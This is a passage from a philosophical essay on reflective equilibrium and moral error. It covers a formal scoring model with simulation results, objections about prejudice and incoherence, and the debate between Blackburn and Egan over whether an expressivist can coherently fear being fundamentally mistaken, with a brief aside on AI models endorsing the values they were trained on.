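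Norman Daniels developed the wide version from 1979 onwards, and emphasised background theories, such as those about human psychology, how societies work and what morality is for. A theory of how people respond to authority might support the woman's principle, if villagers obey an order more reliably when they have had a say in it. The principle would lose some support if she learned that villages that stop to deliberate usually have more deaths from disease.

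Daniels required a background theory to rest partly on grounds other than the judgements it is meant to support. Suppose the woman believes that villagers always rebel when nobody asks them. This theory supports her disapproval if she believes it because she has seen it happen in several villages, but not if she believes it only because the magistrate's conduct seems so wrong to her.

Ideal observers can also have a place in wide reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the devices that a person can use to select principles, as long as the device itself fits her judgements. This suggests that she should give the observer the traits that fit best with everything else she believes, and stop consulting him if no version of him fits.

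### What it adds to comparing cases

When the woman compared the steward with the magistrate, she saw that her verdicts were hard to reconcile, but she couldn't tell which one to give up. Reflective equilibrium gives her more grounds for choosing. If a principle fits twenty of her judgements and conflicts with one, she has some reason to give up that one. The principle may also appeal to her in its own right, or follow from a background theory that she accepts for other reasons. It may also apply to cases she has never thought about, where she can see whether she likes the results.

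These judgements may not have to be feelings. Beisbart and Brun argue in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024) that the method doesn't depend on intuitions, although critics often describe the judgements that way. A method that used only intuitions would exclude beliefs that a person got from memory, perception or reasoning from a theory. It would also include some intuitions that she thinks are false, if it used all of them. The woman may feel contempt when the magistrate stammers, but since she decided long ago that stammering is no fault, she doesn't need a principle that accommodates her contempt.

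A person using reflective equilibrium starts from the judgements she accepts, which may differ from what she feels. If Hume is right that feelings don't represent anything, a feeling can't agree or disagree with a principle, so she first has to turn her disapproval into a judgement, such as that a magistrate did wrong. But people can also start from judgements they got from scripture or from what seems to them self-evident, so Burnet could have used the method as easily as Hutcheson. A sentimentalist who uses it therefore has to argue separately that considered judgements rest on feelings.

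### A formal model

"Agree" and "fit" are vague, and some critics have doubted that there is a definite method behind them. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) responds with a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences, each of which a person can accept, reject or leave open, and a fixed set of valid arguments that determines which sentences follow from which.

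The person's *commitments* are her views about the sentences. She can't both accept and reject the same sentence, but her commitments may conflict in ways that take some reasoning to discover. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The theory's *content* is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves. The model gives her commitments and theory three marks, each with a maximum of 1:

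- *Account* measures how well the theory's content matches her commitments. It equals 1 − (d/N)². To find d, count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 for each part of the theory's content on which she has no view.
- *Systematicity* measures how much follows from how few principles. It equals 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
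- *Faithfulness* measures how far she has kept her initial commitments. It equals 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed. She can add new commitments at no cost.

Her overall score is a weighted sum:

score = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

The weights a, s and f are non-negative and add up to 1. A combination of commitments and theory with the highest possible score is a *global optimum*. If her commitments also match the theory's content exactly, she is in *full* reflective equilibrium.

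The model also describes how she might get there:

1. She keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score.
2. She keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score.
3. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that her score never falls and that the process always ends. They call this a model of narrow reflective equilibrium, but point out that the fixed arguments could include some that rely on background theories.

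Freivogel gives a small example in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023). A person initially thinks that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. She then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Many people would keep their judgement about the trolley and reject the principle.

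### How the weights decide which judgement goes

The following example is the author's own and uses the original formulas. The woman starts with five judgements:

- The steward did right to close a poisoned well without asking.
- The doctor did right to burn infected bedding without asking.
- The magistrate did wrong to close a poisoned well without asking.
- The brewer did wrong to dam the stream for profit without asking.
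- The landlord did wrong to fence off a spring for profit without asking.

She has no view yet about three principles. The *strict* principle is that acting without asking is always wrong, the *rescue* principle is that it is right if it saves lives, and the *profit* principle is that it is wrong if done for profit. That makes eight sentences. For simplicity, we can treat "right" and "wrong" as opposites.

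The strict principle entails that all five people did wrong. It also entails the profit principle and rules out the rescue principle. The rescue principle entails that the steward, the doctor and the magistrate did right. The profit principle entails that the brewer and the landlord did wrong.

The table compares three positions she could end up in. In each, her commitments match the theory's content exactly, so account is 1. The weight for account is always 0.55, and the last three columns give the overall score for different values of the other two weights.

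| Theory | What she gives up | Systematicity | Faithfulness | s = 0.35, f = 0.10 | s = 0.30, f = 0.15 | s = 0.03, f = 0.42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict principle | Her praise of the steward and the doctor | 1 | 0.938 | **0.994** | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| Rescue and profit principles | Her condemnation of the magistrate | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.993 | **0.993** | 0.993 |
| Profit principle and her first three judgements | Nothing | 0.859 | 1 | 0.951 | 0.958 | **0.996** |

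The figures in bold are the highest scores any position can reach with those weights. With the weights from Freivogel's example, the best position is to condemn everyone, including the steward and the doctor. If we move just 0.05 from systematicity to faithfulness, the best position is instead to clear the magistrate. If systematicity has almost no weight, she keeps all five judgements, and her theory is little more than a list of them.

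The margins are small but enough to change the answer, even though the magistrate, the steward and the doctor are the same in every column. To choose between the columns, she has to decide how much she values a simple theory compared with her initial judgements.

The step-by-step process can also miss the best position. With the first set of weights, the strict principle has the highest score once she has adjusted her judgements to it. But before she adjusts anything, the rescue and profit principles fit her five judgements better, so she chooses them in the first step. In the second step she drops her complaint about the magistrate. She then can't raise her score by changing only her theory or only her commitments, so she stops.

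### What the simulations found

Getting stuck in this way was uncommon in the first simulations. Beisbart and colleagues used seven sentences with fixed arguments and ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95 per cent of cases it ended at a global optimum, and 75 per cent of those optima were full equilibria. When they instead used four fixed sets of initial commitments and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

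Freivogel used simulations to study whether people who start with different commitments end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences, and two random sets of initial commitments for each. In 13,621 of the 26,000 cases, the simulated person could reach at least one full equilibrium. About 77 per cent of these people could reach only one. The rest could reach several from the same starting point, because the model chooses at random between options with equal scores.

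Agreement between two people was rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each person could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in only 27 per cent of these pairs. But people moved closer together. Of the pairs he compared, only 7 per cent had compatible commitments at the start, while 31 per cent did at the end.

Freivogel also ran the process from all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. For a typical set, the runs reached only about 22 different full equilibria, so the method ruled out most combinations of judgements. He takes this as evidence against the charge that the method can justify anything. However, the method did not rule out any single judgement, because in all 30 sets every sentence was accepted at the end of at least one run and rejected at the end of at least one other.

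He suggests that people's views moved closer together because systematicity leaves them fewer theories to choose from. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, much as the villagers' agreement would be if they all judged an official by how he treats the oldest widow.

A different model gave less encouraging results. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated people considering one case at a time, as people do when they discuss thought experiments. When a case conflicts with someone's principle, she can ignore her intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or apply it less strictly. The model ensured that each person reached an equilibrium, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. People could reach different equilibria even if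 they shared many intuitions and principles at the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that real communities reach agreement partly because their members talk to each other, which the simulated people couldn't do in either model.

These results depend heavily on how researchers set up the models. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants with many different weights and numbers of sentences. The results varied so much that they declined to draw any general conclusion about the models' performance. They also looked for trivial results, in which a person ends up with a single commitment and a theory with a single principle. According to *Trivial Endpoints*, an appendix to their report, these made up about 1 per cent of global optima in the original model and 8 per cent in one variant. One possible cause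 is that any theory with only one principle gets the highest score for systematicity, however little follows from it.

### Coherent fiction

In 1979 Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral judgements people start with are credible. Someone may firmly believe each of her judgements and fit them together perfectly, but the events in a novel can also fit together perfectly without being true. If the judgements have no credibility to begin with, their coherence can't justify them.

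Goodman and Israel Scheffler had already accepted in the 1950s that coherence can only raise credibility that already exists. Suppose we have no idea whether the magistrate had the water tested, and three villagers who haven't spoken to each other all say that he did. If each is right about such things 60 per cent of the time, their agreement makes it about 77 per cent likely that he did. If each is only guessing, and so is right half the time, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

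Catherine Elgin has developed this point into a version of the method that requires some commitments to have a little credibility of their own, though never enough to justify them without support from the rest. Beisbart and Brun adopt her version and think it plausible that people can judge fairly well which of their commitments are credible. They point out that everyone except a sceptic about justification has to assume something similar. They leave open how much initial credibility a position needs, and they assume that coherence can raise it far enough.

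This is a good reply for judgements about the water. It helps less with the woman's disapproval because, as with the jury theorem, we would first need to know what makes a disapproval correct. She can say that her calm, informed and impartial disapproval is more credible than her angry disapproval. But to explain why, she has to say what calm people are more likely to get right, and that is the standard she hoped the method would provide.

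The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Brandt that critics concentrate on the judgements people start with and neglect the process that follows. It is hard to deny that someone who has considered many principles and arguments has a more credible view than someone who has considered few and flatly contradicts herself. This is true of most people because they start with some sound judgements that the process can build on. But the reply doesn't answer Brandt's objection that those sound judgements need to come from somewhere.

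### Does it protect prejudice?

Peter Singer complained in 1974 that our moral judgements often come from prejudice, religious upbringing or dogma that we have never examined. A method that fits principles to such judgements may preserve the prejudice and make it look more respectable. Brandt later called the result "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium leaves every judgement open to revision. If a psychologist shows that people condemn an act only because it disgusts them, a person can add this finding to her background theories and discount her own disgust. Singer finds this reply frustrating because he thinks a method that absorbs every criticism of itself is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the description but denies that it is damaging. He says the method does exclude the view that we can identify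 one class of judgements in advance as justified, or as not worth considering.

Beisbart and Brun add that a person needs to respect her initial commitments only enough to avoid changing the subject. For example, a theory on which promises have no moral force would hardly be a theory of promises. Otherwise, she may revise her commitments as much as she likes, and her desire for a simple and widely applicable theory will often lead her to.

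The formal model shows more exactly when the method is conservative. Freivogel and Cacean studied one variant whose formulas don't square the shortfalls. For that variant, the appendix *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* contains a proof that every global optimum keeps all the initial commitments, even those that contradict each other, if faithfulness has more weight than account. If account has more weight, every global optimum is a full equilibrium, which contains no such contradictions. The original model has no such sharp boundary.

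So the method doesn't have to be conservative, but it may lead people to change the wrong judgements. With the first set of weights, the highest-scoring position condemns a doctor who burned infected bedding, and it scores highest because one principle is simpler than two. If a prejudice is simple and a decent exception to it is complicated, preferring simple theories favours the prejudice.

Rawls's rule that we should discard hesitant judgements can also do harm. Carl Knight, another defender of the method, gives the example of a man with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality but has little confidence in it. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the only ones that might have led him to a better view. One of the villagers who drive out strangers may likewise feel uneasy and be unable to say why. He should keep that judgement and see whether any principle supports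 it, because the method is much less able to correct his views once his unease is gone.

### Killing at random

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could use the method flawlessly and still end up with an abhorrent view. They imagine a person with the considered judgement that killing people at random is morally required. He is calm, well informed and confident, and he has nothing to gain, so Rawls's conditions don't exclude his judgement. If the rest of his views fit it, he can reach equilibrium without giving it up.

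Kelly and McGrath would require people to start only from judgements that are already reasonable or justified. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this, because a person would then need to know which moral judgements are justified before using the method that is supposed to identify them.

Beisbart and Brun also reply that we can't expect a method of justification to turn every starting point into a sensible conclusion. They note that a belief can be justified for one person and not for another who has different evidence, and that people who start with terrible judgements may never reach equilibrium. They also think the method can often detect bad judgements. For example, critics have said that people who feel sure black is due after a run of red at roulette could bring that feeling into equilibrium with a principle that allows the inference. But anyone who is justified in accepting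 probability theory can see from it that the principle is wrong.

Knight compares the random killer with a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches absurd conclusions while apparently following scientific procedure. We don't usually blame scientific procedure for such conclusions.

In both comparisons, though, something other than the person's beliefs shows that he is mistaken. The gambler who bets on black will find that black comes up no more often than before. The creationist has to explain fossils. If the random killer felt some pity for his victims, the pity might count against his view in a similar way, since he would have to explain it away. But Kelly and McGrath can stipulate that he feels none, and then a sentimentalist can't point to anything the killer has overlooked.

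Scanlon replies differently, saying that we can accept that a person has searched for equilibrium carefully and with full information, and still deny that he is justified in accepting the principles he ends up with. This lets us say what most of us want to say about the random killer. But if two people can both be in equilibrium when only one is justified, equilibrium isn't enough for justification, and we need to know what else the justified person has.

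### More than one equilibrium

People may also reach different equilibria without any of them holding an abhorrent view. Beisbart and Brun distinguish several ways this can happen. People may want different things from a theory, accept different background theories, or start with different commitments. Even if they agree on all of this, they may resolve conflicts in a different order or choose differently between two equally good revisions. The order in which the woman hears about cases can affect her in the same way, and reflection doesn't reliably prevent this.

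They reply that we shouldn't expect a method of justification to give everyone the same answer. They compare this to quantum mechanics, where physicists have several rival accounts of what happens in a measurement. Each account does better than the others in some respects and worse in others, and nobody thinks a new theory of justification would settle which one to accept.

Scanlon sensibly suggests that two people who disagree should go back over their reasoning to find where it diverged. They may have started with different judgements, or one may have considered a principle that the other missed. Each can then ask whether the other made the better decision at that point. If the woman learns that her neighbour cleared the magistrate because he gave more weight than she did to simplicity in a theory, she may decide that he gave it too much, or realise that she gave it too little.

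If neither the woman nor her neighbour finds a mistake, Scanlon would say that both views may be equally justified. He calls this pluralism and denies that it is relativism, because the judgement that two views are equally justified may itself be objective. That may satisfy them while they are only talking. But when the village votes on whether to dismiss the magistrate, each must choose a side, and the method gives neither a reason to think the other's vote is a mistake.

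Physicists don't conclude from the existence of several justified theories that there are several truths about measurement. A moral realist can say the same about the magistrate. Rawls thought that someone could use the method without assuming that there are objective moral truths, and most sentimentalists would welcome that. But if there is no moral truth beyond what people accept in equilibrium, then when two people reach different but equally good equilibria, neither can be mistaken.

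### A standard or a procedure?

"Reflective equilibrium" can refer to the process of adjusting judgements and principles or to the state in which that process is supposed to end. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish the two and ask which is more fundamental. On one view, a person is justified because she followed the right steps, whatever state they led to. On the other, the steps are good only because they tend to lead to a good state.

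The process of reflective equilibrium can't be the standard of correctness on its own. The random killer followed its steps correctly, and the woman who used it with the first set of weights reached a position that scored lower than another she could have held. We could tell this only by comparing the two scores, and someone who treated the process as the final standard would have no reason to compare them.

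The state looks more like a standard, since we can use it to say that one combination of judgements and principles is better than another, and it does correct some errors. If the woman condemns all secrecy but keeps secrets for her friends, or defends her verdict with a principle she would reject in every other case, she is not in equilibrium and has a reason to change something. Resolving the inconsistency would improve her view by a standard she already accepts.

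But the score depends on the weights and on where she started. Beisbart and colleagues say that certain weights might be part of the method itself, that they might vary with the subject, or that each person might choose her own. They don't decide between these options, but they note that the method could seem quite arbitrary if each person chose for herself. The woman could then pick weights that favour clearing the magistrate or condemning the doctor, depending on which result she preferred.

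She could sensibly try to justify her weights by bringing them into equilibrium with her other beliefs about what makes a theory good. She might discover that she cares more about simplicity in a theory of officials than she can defend. But she would again have to decide how much to respect her initial beliefs about weights and how much to value a simple account of them. She can use the method to find where her views don't fit together and repair them in an orderly way. But the repair can make her more correct about the magistrate, and not just more coherent, only if some of her initial judgements were already right.

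## Whether a judge can discover errors in its own standards

If the woman suspects that many of her initial judgements were wrong, she may want to check her moral sense as a whole, but she has no second moral sense to check it with.

Hutcheson's example of the two observers suggests how such a check would turn out. The benevolent observer preferred our moral sense and the malicious one preferred a reversed sense that approves of malice, so each chose according to the affections it already had. The woman would refuse a drug that reversed her moral sense, because she would imagine herself cheering for a man who poisoned a well. A woman whose moral sense was already reversed might refuse the antidote, because she would imagine herself admiring people who carry water to the sick. Both refusals would be sincere, so neither woman's refusal is evidence that she is right.

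### A moral sense that approves of itself

Hume still thought it important that our moral sense can approve of itself. At the end of the *Treatise*, he says the moral sense gains force when, "reflecting on itself, it approves of those principles, from whence it is deriv'd". In his theory, this sense derives from sympathy, which we admire in people. He thought this gave him an advantage over those who call the moral sense an original instinct, since they have no such source to approve of. Hutcheson could reply that the instinct comes from God's kindness, which we also admire.

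A moral sense can fail this test. Nietzsche argued in 1887 that the morality of kindness and humility grew out of weak people's resentment of the strong. If the woman came to believe this about her own morality, she would have to condemn its origin, because she despises spite. The imaginary villagers might learn that their grandparents began to hate strangers because a landlord spread lies about them. If the villagers also hate being manipulated, they have a reason to doubt their feelings about strangers without needing an independent standard.

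Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), reads Hume's remark as a justification of morality. On her reading, whether morality has a rightful claim on us depends on whether we can still endorse it once we understand what it is and where it came from. If we can, Hume has no further question to answer. She contrasts this with Hume's earlier finding that reason fails this kind of test, because when it examines its own reliability, it undermines our confidence in all its conclusions. But she thinks Hume stopped too soon, because he asks only whether we endorse our moral dispositions in general, when an agent has to ask this about each motive before acting on it.

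But passing the test proves much less than failing it. If a clerk audits his own accounts and finds money missing, something is probably wrong, but if he finds nothing, he may just have made the same mistake twice. Suppose the villagers' contempt for strangers came from loyalty to one another during hard winters. Because they admire loyalty, they would approve of their moral sense and its source, and go on driving strangers out. Even a reversed moral sense would pass if it had come from malice, though it would fail if it had come from sympathy.

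The AI company Anthropic faces a similar circularity with its Claude models. In the constitution it published for them in January 2026, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse the document's values, but acknowledges that this endorsement is not strong evidence that the values are right, because training on the document shapes it. The same problem affects a test in which Anthropic asked Claude models whether they endorse the text. In 2025, Matthew Brophy proposed using wide reflective equilibrium to align language models. As in the clerk's case, a model's objection to its principles would probably be more informative to developers than its approval.

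### What it is to fear being wrong

Blackburn asks what a person is thinking when she thinks that one of her own moral judgements might be wrong. This question is difficult for expressivists because they think that moral judgements are more like wanting than believing. Bex-Priestley (2018) points out in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* that a man who believes that the cat is on the mat is mistaken if it isn't there. If he only wants it to be there, he is disappointed but has made no mistake. Expressivists therefore have to explain what a mistake in a moral judgement would be.

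Quasi-realists can explain some talk of error easily. They hold that when the woman says it is *true* that the magistrate did wrong, she expresses the same disapproval as when she says only that he did wrong. To call her neighbour mistaken is to disagree with him. But Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, observes that this account doesn't help her make sense of doubts about herself, because it only gives her new words for what she already thinks.

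Blackburn proposed an answer in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He thinks other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and that it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he never does the same. When he fears that he is wrong, he fears that his opinion depends on such a defect and that he would give it up if he improved.

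The woman may have any of these defects. She may not have seen the report on the water, or may have missed the worry in the magistrate's voice. She may resent anyone in authority, as she did at fifteen. She may never have pictured a child dying of poison, and she may be condemning in the magistrate what she excuses in her cousin the miller. If she suspects any of these defects, she has a definite reason to doubt her judgement and can begin to investigate.

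She will have to rely on some of her standards while she examines others. Blackburn borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared us to sailors repairing their boat at sea. The woman can rely on her sense of fairness while she examines her respect for authority, and later do the reverse, but she can't examine all her standards at once.

The qualities that Blackburn admires can also conflict. After a year of reading mortality tables, the woman might be better informed but less sensitive. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, therefore thinks the account must include her overall standards for judging, which determine how much each quality matters. These standards can change too. To show how, Bex-Priestley imagines a hall of possible observers, in which those further north are better informed and those further east are more sensitive. He picks one of them,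 Irene, as his ideal, but Irene may think she could do better by becoming like Jon, who may want to become like Karen.

This series might end with an observer who wants no further change. It might instead go on for ever, in which case the truth would be whatever all the observers agree on after some point. If Karen admires Irene, the series goes round in a circle, and the truth would be what everyone in the circle agrees on. Bex-Priestley claims only that someone who admires the observers will expect them to believe truths, not that their agreement makes anything true. Irene might also admire two people whose own ideals lead in different directions, which is the problem Carlsmith found with idealised selves.

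### Egan's argument

Blackburn's account explains most ordinary moral doubt. Andy Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that it fails for one kind of error. He calls a judgement *stable* if the person who makes it wouldn't give it up after any change that she would regard as an improvement. A *fundamental error* is a stable judgement that is wrong.

Ridge notes that when there is a series of changes, "regard as an improvement" could mean three things. The woman might regard all the changes as improvements before she makes any of them, regard them all as improvements after she has made the last one, or regard each one as an improvement when she makes it. He prefers the last reading because, if a judgement is stable in that sense, she has no rational way to abandon it.

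We can set out Egan's argument using the woman and her neighbour:

1. The woman's judgement is stable if no series of changes that she would regard as improvements would lead her to give it up.
2. On Blackburn's account, to think that her judgement might be mistaken is to think that some series of improvements might lead her to give it up.
3. When she thinks about improvements, she is thinking about the changes that she would regard as improvements.
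4. So to think that her judgement is both stable and mistaken, she would have to think that no such series would lead her to give it up and that some such series would.
5. This is a contradiction, so she can know without any investigation that she is not in fundamental error.
6. She can consistently think that her neighbour is in fundamental error. His judgement might survive every change that *he* would regard as an improvement but not the changes that *she* would.
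7. So she must think that other people are open to a kind of error from which she has a guarantee of immunity.

Egan says that Blackburn's account is smug in just the way Blackburn wanted to avoid. Suppose, to use Allan Gibbard's example, that Caligula aims only at making others suffer as much as possible, and that his views are perfectly coherent. Nothing he would count as an improvement would change his mind. On Blackburn's account, a judge can say that Caligula is wrong and will never find out, but she can't suppose that she is in the same position herself, however humble she tries to be.

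Her neighbour can go through the same steps. If both are expressivists and their opposing judgements of the magistrate are stable, each will conclude that the other is cut off from the truth. Ridge doubts that this is coherent, since each can see that the other has the same guarantee.

The guarantee is only that the woman can't suppose she has a mistake that no change she would welcome could reveal. She could still be wrong about the most important moral questions, as long as such a change could show her the mistake. And because she can't tell which of her judgements are stable, the guarantee doesn't show that she is right about the magistrate or anything else.

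### Improvements that don't look like improvements

Blackburn replied in 2009 by rejecting the third step. He distinguishes two claims about a judgement that is firmly entrenched in his outlook. One is that the judgement is true if no actual improvement to his outlook would undermine it. The other is that it is true if no change he would recognise as an improvement would undermine it. He accepts the first but denies the second, which Egan's argument needs.

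People sometimes mistake decline for progress. A convert to a cult may regard every stage of his conversion as an improvement and every doubt as a relapse. A kind man who grows callous over many years may think he is becoming realistic. Their judgements might stay the same after any change they would regard as an improvement, but only because they have become bad at recognising improvements. The woman can fear that she will become like them or already has.

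Blackburn's distinction helps most when a judge has sound standards but misapplies them. Suppose she values sensitivity, but would mistake any increase in her own sensitivity for weakness and resist it. Her disapproval of the magistrate could then be stable in Egan's sense, even though it would not survive a change that meets her own standard. She can fear that her disapproval is like this without contradicting herself.

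But we can repair Egan's argument by redefining stability. On the new definition, a person's judgement is stable if it would survive every change that meets her standards, whether or not she would notice that the change meets them. She can then no longer explain a fundamental error as a misapplication of her standards, so the standards themselves would have to be wrong. The case of the convert to the cult causes no trouble for us, because we judge his conversion by our own standards. But it doesn't show what it would be to think that those standards, correctly applied, lead us wrong.

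Sebastian Köhler raised a related objection in 2015, arguing that Blackburn had not described a coherent state of mind that "I might be stably mistaken" could express. The speaker would have to approve of a series of changes that might lead her to abandon her judgement, and also believe that no change she considers an improvement would do so. Ridge agrees that Blackburn needs to explain what that state of mind is. Quasi-realists say they can earn the right to talk like realists, so they can't accuse a critic who asks them to do so of begging the question.

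### Smugness in conversation

In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) thinks we should ask what is bad about being smug. He describes it as a vice in people who disagree and have to talk to each other. A good judge avoids both smugness and the opposite vice, which is having so little confidence in one's convictions that one gives them up whenever anybody objects. Lenman admits that he is "pretty smug" about his conviction that torture is wrong, but doesn't think he is much at fault.

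His remedy is that the woman shouldn't expect her neighbour to be more willing to change his mind about the magistrate than she is. If she brings as much humility to their argument as she demands from him, he has no reason to call her smug, even if she can't make sense of the idea that she is in fundamental error.

Lenman also thinks that people rarely disagree in a way that no improvement could resolve. Even when they disagree deeply, they agree about many other things, and they are usually badly informed and not very rational. By talking to her neighbour at all, the woman normally implies that she hopes one of them can persuade the other. She would be wise to keep that hope for a long time, because it is hard to know in advance that a disagreement is hopeless.

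For the remaining cases, Lenman imagines the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and rather horrible. He calls them "just very different" and sees no point in saying that they are wrong and we are right, because we use moral judgements to settle conflicts with people we want to live with in a moral community, and the Others aren't among them.

This concedes much to Egan, because Lenman doesn't try to explain how we might be wrong and the Others right. He says that moral truth, as expressivists understand it, isn't objective enough for us to be cut off from it in the way Egan describes. He worries instead that people might become cut off from each other. Gamester objects that the Others might travel to Earth, and then we would have to live with them.

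The imaginary villagers are a more awkward case because they could follow Lenman's advice faithfully. They could argue with one another about how to treat strangers, and each show as much humility as they expect from the others. But they would leave the strangers out of these conversations, because they don't want to live in a moral community with them. Reciprocity protects people from one another's arrogance only when they are in the same conversation, so it wouldn't protect the strangers.

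### "Would" and "could"

Ridge tries to give the woman a coherent way to say that she might be fundamentally mistaken. He is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he admits that it might stay in the air, because he can't completely rule out a fairy holding it up. These thoughts are consistent because "would" concerns only situations much like the actual one, while "might" concerns everything that he hasn't ruled out with certainty.

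Likewise, he believes that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, and he thinks no improvement would lead him to give up this belief. He is confident that a moral saint whose opinion he greatly respected would agree. But he isn't certain, because he hasn't excluded the remote possibility of meeting evidence or an argument that would allow him, by his own standards, to abandon the belief. So he can say both that his belief is stable and that it might be mistaken.

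Gamester points out that Ridge has explained how someone can think that her judgement is stable and also think that it might be mistaken, but not how she can think that it might be *both stable and mistaken*. Just as the pen doesn't fall in the remote possibility where it stays up, Ridge's belief about pleasure isn't stable in the remote possibility where he gives it up. The woman wanted to make sense of a situation in which she is wrong and no improvement would reveal it, but Ridge has described one in which an improvement does.

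Ridge considers a revised version of Egan's argument about *hyper-stable* judgements, which no possible improvement could overturn. He accepts that an expressivist who is sure that one of her judgements is hyper-stable can't also think that she might be mistaken about it. But he thinks the fault lies in her certainty, not in expressivism, because she ought not to be so sure of any substantive moral judgement. Clever philosophers have argued that nothing is good or bad, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their view no chance of being true. The only exceptions he allows are obvious tautologies, such as that pleasure is either good or not good, and everyone is in the same position about these.

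Ridge's solution also depends on expressivists being able to explain degrees of moral confidence, which he acknowledges is "no trivial commitment". Michael Smith argued in 2002 that they can't separate how certain someone is of a moral judgement from how important she thinks the matter is. The woman may be certain that jumping a queue is wrong but think it trivial, and be unsure whether the magistrate did wrong but think it very serious if he did. If her judgement is a feeling of disapproval, its strength can't measure both certainty and importance. Ridge is cautiously optimistic that a more complex theory can deal with this, and he counts reducing two problems to one as progress.

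### Accepting the guarantee

Bex-Priestley thinks that Egan is right about what expressivists have to believe. An expressivist needn't be certain that any of her judgements is stable. If she even considers the possibility that one is, she is committed to thinking that, necessarily, if it is stable, it is true. To deny this, she would have to think that a judgement could survive all the changes she considers improvements but might not survive the changes she approves of, and these are the same changes. A realist can easily deny it, so Blackburn's project of saying everything that realists say fails here.

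According to Bex-Priestley, an expressivist then has three options. She can hope that everyone, including Caligula, would eventually reach the same views if they kept improving by their own standards. She can say that Caligula's stable judgements are true for him and hers are true for her. Or she can insist that Caligula is wrong and accept that she has a guarantee he lacks. Bex-Priestley chooses the third, because he can't bring himself to say that Caligula speaks the truth about torture.

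He doesn't think this makes him smug in the ordinary sense. He believes that any of his moral judgements may be false, and that many people are better at moral inquiry than he is. He also believes that everyone he has met can find out the moral truth, though he had to learn that from experience. The guarantee means only that checking his views isn't hopeless, so it gives him no reason to stop.

Bex-Priestley even considers this an advantage over realism. If realists are right, the woman can worry that Caligula has access to the moral facts and she doesn't, and she may find it hard to say why that isn't so. He argues that an expressivist can't coherently have this worry about herself.

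But if Caligula is an expressivist, he can use the same argument to conclude that he isn't cut off from the truth. Bex-Priestley would answer that he can find the truth because he has the qualities of a decent inquirer, which Caligula lacks, and not because of who he is. Caligula would name different qualities, such as steadiness at the sight of pain. The argument may explain why neither of them can completely doubt his own standards, but it gives neither any evidence that those standards are good.

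### When there is no determinate answer

Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is partly right. If Caligula is less sensitive and less imaginative than the woman, she has a reason, beyond the fact that she is herself, to think him open to errors that she isn't. But suppose that by her own standards her neighbour's outlook is no worse than hers. Perhaps he is better informed and she is more consistent, and she has no precise way to weigh these against each other. It would then be arbitrary for her to say that his stable judgements may be false and hers can't be.

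To remove the asymmetry, Gamester first takes the set of all outlooks that someone could reach through a series of changes, each of which she would consider an improvement when she made it. The set *favours* a judgement if, from every outlook in it, she could reach one where she accepts the judgement and would continue to accept it after any further such changes.

Suppose the woman could spend a year with the families who used the well, after which she would condemn the magistrate and no further improvement would change her verdict. Or she could spend the year nursing people poisoned by another well, after which she would not condemn him and, again, no further improvement would change her verdict. Then her possible improvements favour neither verdict. Inquiry would settle the matter no better than a coin toss, because her verdict would depend on which year she chose. If both years would end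 in her condemning him, and so would every other course she might take, her possible improvements favour condemning him.

Gamester then combines her possible improvements with her neighbour's. It is determinately correct to condemn the magistrate only if both collections favour condemning him. If her collection favours condemning the magistrate and her neighbour's favours clearing him, neither verdict is determinately correct or incorrect. She no longer has an immunity that her neighbour lacks, because the same test applies to both of them.

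She must also decide whose outlooks to include. Gamester includes those she would judge reasonable if her own inquiry went well, not just those she respects today, so she can be wrong about who is worth listening to. If she dismisses the magistrate's clerk as a fool but would respect him with better information, his possible improvements also count.

Indeterminacy can be ordinary. Tapping someone's shoulder to get their attention is permissible and punching them isn't, but some blows between the two are so borderline that no further information would tell us whether they are permissible. *Expressivism and moral vagueness* (Gamester, 2025) develops the idea that a moral question is indeterminate when no further inquiry would settle it. The magistrate's week may be such a case. An official with a morning to spare needn't call a meeting, and one with a year to spare should, but there may be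 no exact number of days at which failing to call one becomes wrong.

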